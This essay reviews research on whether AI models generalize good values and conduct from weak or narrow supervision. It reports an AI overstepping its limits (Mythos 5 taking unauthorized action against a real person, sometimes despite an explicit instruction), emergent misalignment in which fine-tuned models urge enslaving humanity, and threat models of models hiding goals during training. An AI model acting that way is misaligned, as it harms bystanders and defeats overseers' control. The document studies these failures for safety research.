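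### Whether human errors are easier to copy

Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will generalize worse. If so, humans may get worse results than small language models did as supervisors, because pretraining on human writing makes people easier to imitate.

One commenter mentioned a robot hand trained with human ratings, which learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. The optimistic reply was that the robot had learned everything from those ratings, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining and human ratings adjust it only a little. Developers also commonly penalize a chat assistant for moving too far from the model it started as.

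The pessimistic answer was that a language model learns what fools people during pretraining. Flattery and popular falsehoods are common in human writing, so a model can produce them without changing much from its pretrained state. To tell raters falsehoods they would accept, even when it knows better, the model would need only a small change in when it uses this existing ability.

But pretraining also teaches a model to predict experts and people who disagree with the raters, so the model still has to use the labels to work out whose judgment to follow. If many of the labels contain a common misconception, they will favor an ordinary person's judgment over an expert's, but they may favor the expert's if the raters mostly avoid the misconception.

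This makes errors that most raters share especially important. Suppose five raters judge each answer independently and the majority decides. The majority will be wrong about 16% of the time if 30% of people hold a certain misconception, and about 84% of the time if 70% hold it. Adding more raters would improve the labels in the first case. In the second, it would make the labels worse and the error more regular, and so easier for a student to copy.

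Experiments with model supervisors provide little evidence about how easily students would copy human supervisors' errors. Even the ChatGPT comparisons used people's choices as the correct labels, so a student that reproduced all the raters' mistakes would have scored perfectly. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest models and checking whether the results looked similar. In a related proposal, called sandwiching, people with less expertise supervise the model and people with more expertise judge the result. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated researchers don't settle the question, because they used language models as both supervisor and student.

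Researchers could also make the student familiar with its supervisor without involving people. They could train the student to predict a small model's answers on many unrelated tasks, until it could predict that model about as well as language models predict people. The small model would then supervise the student on a new task, with no verdict in the prompt. If the student still did much better than its supervisor, that would be real evidence for the benign reading, because the student could easily have imitated the supervisor but didn't. If the gain disappeared, the original results probably depended heavily on the student's unfamiliarity with its supervisor.

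## From correct answers to values and conduct

The argument's last premise is that a model's tendency to learn the intended rule applies to its values as well as its answers. Accuracy on chess puzzles or science questions can't establish this, whatever the reason a student model doesn't copy its supervisor's errors, because a model that can identify the right action may still not take it.

### Representing, saying and doing

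Suppose a model is writing a progress report on a project that has fallen behind schedule. It could get honesty right at three different levels:

| Level | In the example | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Representing what is right | The model's internal activity differs between an honest draft and a misleading one | Train a simple classifier on that activity |
| Saying what is right | Asked whether hiding the delay would be dishonest, the model answers yes | Ask questions that have an answer key |
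| Acting on it | The report mentions the delay | Give the model the task and read what it writes |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. The weak-to-strong experiments already show a gap between the top two rows, since simple classifiers applied to the student models' internal activity were right more often than the models' own answers.

The ethics datasets that Burns and colleagues used test only the middle row, because they describe an act or a situation and ask for a judgment about it. A student that beats its supervisor on these questions has become better at giving the verdicts in the answer key. The questions don't test whether it would act on those verdicts, even when that meant passing up a reward or giving up another goal. A model could judge accurately what people consider wrong and still use that knowledge to deceive them.

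The ChatGPT comparisons come closer to testing conduct, and students recovered little of the performance gap on them. But the student only judged replies that others had written, and nobody then trained an assistant to satisfy its judgments.

### Weak supervision for safety and toxicity

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) applied the method to tasks closer to alignment, using small, old models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 families. For safety and legal reasoning, GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium.

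The safety task was to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, using 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe examples. The supervisor scored 72.5%, the student 75.0% and the ceiling 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.18. When several weak supervisors voted on the labels, the student's accuracy rose to 75.4%, but PGR fell to 0.17 because the supervisors had improved too. In the legal task, the model decided whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. Both tasks test judgment, and the legal one mostly tests reading comprehension.

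Only the toxicity task measured what the student wrote. The models continued passages of text, and Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The usual formula gives a PGR of (0.259 − 0.222)/(0.259 − 0.200), or about 0.63. The paper reports 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained.

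So a student can write less toxic text than the model that trained it. But Ye and colleagues don't report how toxic the strong model's writing was before training, so it is hard to tell how much the weak supervision helped. Completing a sentence politely is also a very small part of conduct. In one of their examples, the supervisor and the student both failed to recognize an unsafe prompt and answered it.

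Jeon and colleagues also examined replies written by their preference-trained models. In a scenario about a lethal poison, ChatGPT-4o judged only two of the replies safer than the one the dataset marked as preferred. One came from the model trained on correct labels, and the other from the student that had learned how much to trust each of several supervisors. This is one example, and that student had the help of a special training method.

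### Corrections and overrides

In all these experiments, some departures from the supervisor count as success. An early commenter on the OpenAI paper found this confusing as an analogy for aligning a superhuman system. The paper counts the low PGR on the ChatGPT comparisons as a failure, but someone could call it good news, because the student learned the preferences it was given instead of treating them as a flawed version of some other, "correct" set and learning those.

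A student that departs from a wrong label on a science question has corrected a mistake, but on a question of values it may have overridden a preference. Suppose officials prefer a riverside plan that keeps an old market to one that adds more housing, and the student ranks the housing plan first. Its disagreement with their label could mean that it noticed the market building is about to collapse, which they would want to know, or that it simply gives the market less weight than they do.

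An accuracy score can hide the difference between correcting the officials' mistakes and overriding what they want. Suppose the officials judge 100 pairs of plans and the student disagrees with them on 20. In 12 of these, the officials misunderstood the plans and would change their minds if they knew the facts. In the other 8, they understood the plans and wanted something different from what the student chose. Assume that they would stand by the 80 choices on which the student agrees with them.

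| Who provides the answer key | Officials' score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| The officials, as they actually chose | 100% | 80% |
| The officials, after learning the facts | 88% | 92% |
| Someone who shares the student's priorities | 80% | 100% |

With the middle key and a ceiling of 96%, the student's PGR is 0.5, an ordinary success by the standards of these experiments, even though the student overrode the officials eight times. The top key leaves no gap to recover and counts every override as an error, while the bottom key counts every override as a correction. We can't determine by experiment which key to use, because that depends on whose preferences should count.

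The middle key seems the most reasonable, but it is often unavailable. To write it, someone has to explain the facts to the officials and see what they then choose. This is easy in the case of a collapsing building, but it may be impossible when a system's plan is too complicated for anyone to understand. People want weak-to-strong generalization for those complicated cases.

The commenter accepted that departures are welcome in such cases. People may know roughly what they want, such as a job well done with nobody hurt, without knowing which low-level action would achieve it. If asked to choose between two actions they didn't understand, they would choose more or less at random. But the commenter doubted that anyone would try to align an AI with labels they knew to be worthless. It was also unclear whether the ChatGPT experiment resembled this situation, since the small model would need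 to have the right values and lack only the understanding to apply them.

Another commenter suggested letting the student question the supervisor. The student would form hypotheses about how the supervisor goes wrong, invent cases on which those hypotheses disagree, and send back the ones simple enough for the supervisor to judge reliably. For instance, a student that hypothesizes that flattery raises its ratings could ask directly whether flattery makes an answer better. This could distinguish many corrections from overrides, because the people whose preferences are at stake would make that judgment.

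A student that gets better at learning how its supervisor judges new cases will also get better at learning the supervisor's systematic mistakes. Another commenter warned that performance might therefore get worse before it got better, and would recover only if the student also learned how far the supervisor wanted it to depart from the supervisor's own judgments.

Moral and philosophical questions are harder still, because people disagree about the answers even when they agree on the facts. Burns and colleagues' plan for an AI that does alignment research assumes that developers can leave such questions open. One reader replied that the AI would probably have to settle them itself, and wondered how anyone would know whether it had succeeded. Another reader thought the AI might not have to settle them if people used it only for uncontroversial work, such as extending life.

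### Following instructions on harder tasks

The first commenter also saw a more hopeful route, in which people could tell the model what they want in words instead of labeling actions they can't understand. Developers would train it on a wide range of ordinary tasks, for which they know what good behavior looks like, and rely on it to keep following instructions when the tasks become superhuman. The obvious rule to learn from such training is "do what the instruction says", and it would be bizarre to learn an exception for tasks that require superhuman intelligence. The commenter said this argument doesn't cover a deceptively aligned model, but that labels would be no better against one.

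This is easy-to-hard generalization applied to conduct, and it avoids much of the trouble with overrides because people state their preferences directly. But apart from the bizarre rule, a model might also learn "do what a helpful person would normally do", which almost always agrees with following instructions.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested which of several such rules a model learns. They trained reward models, based mainly on LLaMA-30B, to judge which of two replies followed an instruction better, then tested them on different material, using 69 pairs of training and test sets. The training labels were correct, so the experiments tested how models extend good supervision.

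Models generalized well when the test differed from their training only in subject or difficulty. A model trained to judge Python programs was right on 84% of American history questions. Another model, trained on normal Python and tested on programs in an altered version of the language, reached 96% of the accuracy the researchers thought it capable of.

Other tests compared replies that followed the instruction with replies that only sounded sensible. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though using them would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the reply in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and they favored answers that reflected common human misconceptions.

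So the models had not learned to judge whether a reply follows instructions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that they instead favored personas resembling internet text. Across all the tests, the trained model chose the right reply 66% of the time. It agreed more often, 70% of the time, with the much cruder rule of choosing whichever reply was more predictable to the original pretrained model.

Lack of ability doesn't explain this, because after training on up to 650 examples of the test material itself, the model could judge most kinds of it almost perfectly. Among models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger ones did better when only the subject or difficulty changed, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule.

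Clymer and colleagues built a benchmark of 15 hard cases, chosen partly because ordinary fine-tuning did badly on them. Ordinary fine-tuning improved on the untrained model by 4 out of about 48 possible points. The best method, which used the model's internal representations directly, improved on it by 12, but still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 cases.

The result counts against the benign reading because pretraining seems to have supplied the wrong rule. Models learn from human writing what an agreeable, knowledgeable person tends to say, and this can be more salient than following the instruction, much as what people approve of can be more salient than what is true. Clymer and colleagues suggested a similar explanation but found only weak evidence for it.

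These were small models by current standards, and they judged replies rather than writing them. Today's assistants follow instructions far better, which favors the commenter's proposal. But developers have trained these assistants at length to follow instructions, so their success is weak evidence of what models learn by default.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A reward model that learns the wrong rule makes poor judgments. Narrow training can also change a model's conduct much more widely. In the *Emergent Misalignment* experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that models trained to write code with security flaws began to behave badly in other contexts. *Nature* published an article on the work in January 2026.

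According to Nature Asia, the effect appeared in several leading models, including GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Figures in a Japanese summary from Nature Asia show how far it went in GPT-4o:

| | Original model | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code | Rarely | More than 80% of the time |
| Gives misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions | 0% | About 20% of the time |

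Asked for philosophical reflections, for example, the fine-tuned model answered that AI should enslave humanity. It sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment (2025)* reports that the effect did not arise in comparison models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning on code nor learning to write flawed code was enough to cause the problem. What the examples implied about the assistant seems to have mattered. An assistant that shows a student a security hole is being helpful, unlike one that hides a hole in a user's program.

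Later work found the same thing with other kinds of data. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment (2026)* recounts that researchers made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models broadly misaligned by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A very small change to a model's weights could be enough. The resulting models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a test that only counts refusals could miss the misalignment.

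#### Why it happens

Researchers have not settled what causes emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behavior elsewhere, though how it spreads remains unclear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the scores of misaligned models usually differed significantly from those of the pretrained model. This suggests that the models were not simply returning to their behavior before safety training. If erosion of that training were the whole explanation, the effect would be a direct problem for the benign reading, because the good behavior would have come from safety training and disappeared with it.

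What the model was like before narrow training still matters. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of models reading the test questions before this training, and could predict from it, question by question, how aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also found that narrow training shifted internal activity in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and the unrelated test prompts, which may be how the bad behavior spreads.

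Most of the remedies these papers describe are meant to prevent the effect during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules but found no clear case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned overall. Others have added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behavior to the training examples. The model can then treat the behavior as something it was told to do rather than as part of its character, which resembles the harmless result with educational code.

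#### Whether the direction comes from the data

Models may generalize broadly from good or bad examples, becoming better or worse in many ways, and there is some evidence for this pattern. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger describes an experiment in which researchers first gave a model documents about an invented type of AI that exploits flaws in reward models. They then trained the model to show some of the habits in the documents, and it picked up the others without being trained on them. Hubinger suggests doing the same with good traits by teaching a model everything that an aligned AI would do, then training it on the parts that people can easily check. The model might then pick up the rest in the same way.

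This would be a very useful kind of easy-to-hard generalization. Defenders of the benign reading can also use it to answer *Emergent Misalignment*. The model in that paper seems to have inferred a character from its bad examples, and it might do the same with well-meant ones.

Training data doesn't fully determine how a model generalizes. Clymer and colleagues' training labels were correct, but their models still learned a rule familiar from pretraining instead of the intended one. Narrow training also has a limited effect on other behavior. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time but gave misaligned answers only about 20% of the time, and that was on questions the researchers had selected.

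Supervisors' mistakes create a further difficulty. Weak-to-strong training works when the student discards its supervisor's errors as noise. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the model instead learned from the flaws in its training examples what kind of assistant to be, and extended them to other behavior. The two results are compatible because most of a weak supervisor's labels are usually right, while the insecure code examples all had the same kind of flaw. Human supervision could resemble either case. Raters who occasionally miss a security hole add noise, but raters who consistently reward confident bluffing may teach a model to be the sort of assistant that bluffs, with effects well beyond the answers they rated.

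Neither result gives much evidence that models lean toward good values in particular. Models that extended whatever character their training suggested would produce both results, and would also behave well after good training. The benign reading also predicts that a model will resist mildly bad data, or will choose the better character when its data fits several. Clymer and colleagues came closest to testing the second prediction, and their models often failed.

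### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

Models trained to be good assistants can also fail to act in line with their answers. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorized action against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

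Models on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue with its task and, separately, asked it whether going ahead would cause harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually wrote that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still went ahead in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to go ahead, it still did in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit instruction had much more effect than evidence of harm, which partly supports the hope that people can tell models what they want, although 3 in 25 is a high rate for ignoring such an instruction.

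Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead in situations where they would say, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between action and answer depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the question was only whether the person was real.

These models would do well on an ethics dataset. A student could have a PGR of 1 on questions about described acts and still behave as Mythos 5 did, because the questions present the ethical issue, while in a long task the model has to identify it unprompted. When a model went ahead, it often had not identified the issue, or at least had not written about it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of those runs included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

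When Mythos 5 did consider the matter, it often argued that the target was simulated. Many of its reasons were clearly invalid, and all the invalid ones supported that conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. On this view, the gap between what the model says and what it does can arise because the drive to finish the task changes what it concludes about the facts, so the model isn't always knowingly doing wrong.

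Good conduct can be equally hard to interpret. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 completed the harmful act, so a count of harmful acts would give both a perfect score. But when Opus 5.5 stopped, its reasoning was mainly about harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's was mainly about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore have continued if the act had been easier.

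The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. The experiments covered only cybersecurity challenges, and models sometimes suspected they were in a simulation. More recent Anthropic models behaved much better, but they also recognized more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it is unclear how much their values improved.

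Mythos 5 had extensive training after pretraining, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favored completing tasks partly caused the incident. If they are right, the incident is weak evidence about the tendencies of pretrained models. A defender of the benign reading could say that pretraining gave the model a sound view of harm, which it reported when asked, and that later training taught it to continue with the task anyway. But every useful AI agent goes through such training, so a good tendency that doesn't survive it would be of limited use.

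### Pretraining and what comes after it

The best expert testimony in favor of the benign reading has the same structure. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in November 2025 that most current language models were pretty well aligned, and that pretraining looked increasingly unlikely to produce a misaligned model on its own. In early 2024 Hubinger had put numbers on three ways in which a model's goals could go wrong:

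| Source of misalignment | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at sufficient scale | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | The main problem so far, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly encountered yet |

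Hubinger and colleagues argued in early 2023 that a model trained only to predict text should become a predictor rather than an agent with goals of its own. The argument has held up as models have grown. It removes one reason for pessimism, because it suggests that the pretrained model probably isn't a hostile agent waiting for its chance. Burns and colleagues also listed this as one of their assumptions.

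This is not enough to support the benign reading, because a system can lack bad goals without having good ones. A system that predicts text well can write as a conscientious engineer or as a swindler, and only the text and its later training favor one over the other. The absence of bad goals does mean that trainers start from something neutral, with the concepts of good conduct already available, so a modest amount of training may be enough to bring out a decent assistant. Hubinger thinks that small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a persona that the pretrained model could already produce.

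Selecting a good persona may become harder as models improve. Training that rewards success will not select the persona of a superintelligent AI until the model is strong enough to imitate one convincingly. After that, such personas may score best, including misaligned ones that are good at hiding their misalignment. Hubinger expects the crude misbehavior of recent years, such as blackmail in test scenarios, to be replaced by misbehavior that is harder to detect. Good behavior in tests would then be weaker evidence of alignment.

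Enough training on long real-world tasks could produce a coherent agent with long-term goals, since tasks such as running a company well reward gathering resources and influence. Most such agents would have a reason to behave well during training to keep their goals. Once a model did this, training on outcomes would no longer push its goals in a good direction. Weak-to-strong results have almost no bearing on this possibility, because a student model answering a fixed set of questions has no comparable incentive. The Mythos 5 incident involved a long task, but it looks more like excessive eagerness to finish than a plan to protect hidden goals.

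### Safety training that carried over

The most encouraging results on conduct come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which Claude agents developed training methods against ten known alignment failures. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks. To check whether the improvements extended beyond those benchmarks, the researchers kept another benchmark hidden and ran audits in which an AI tried to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation.

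According to Anthropic's August 2026 summary, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the audits showed improvement in almost every case. The methods still worked when the researchers used them to train other models up to 4.7 times larger, though each larger model needed its own training.

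Some of these results reflect well on the pretrained models as well as the methods. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods built training data from the model's own outputs. The models could evidently already produce much of the desired behavior, and training made it more reliable. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a rare case of a weaker model improving a stronger one's conduct, although the difference in ability was small and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the score.

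But these results come from deliberate training, not default generalization. The gains measure how far the models moved from their starting behavior, so the failures were there to begin with. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each failure and kept those that scored well, which was possible only because someone had already built tests for these failures. The early version of Opus 4.8 had also already received some alignment training.

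Generalization also depended on how the agents did the work. When they improved scores on just one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. Two methods with similar scores could also lead to different conduct elsewhere, which a developer could not have predicted from those scores alone. Chen and colleagues had some agents look for more novel methods, and these methods did at least as well on the target benchmarks as the usual ones. In the audits, the novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

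Relying on a model's own tendencies can backfire. Africa and Mani, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that training a model to be consistent with itself can reinforce misaligned tendencies it already has. The confidence loss carries the same risk because it strengthens a student's own answers.

The tests' limits matter more for values than for accuracy. The tests cover known failures, but new or rare ones may have no benchmark, and the results are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the stage of training that worries Hubinger most.
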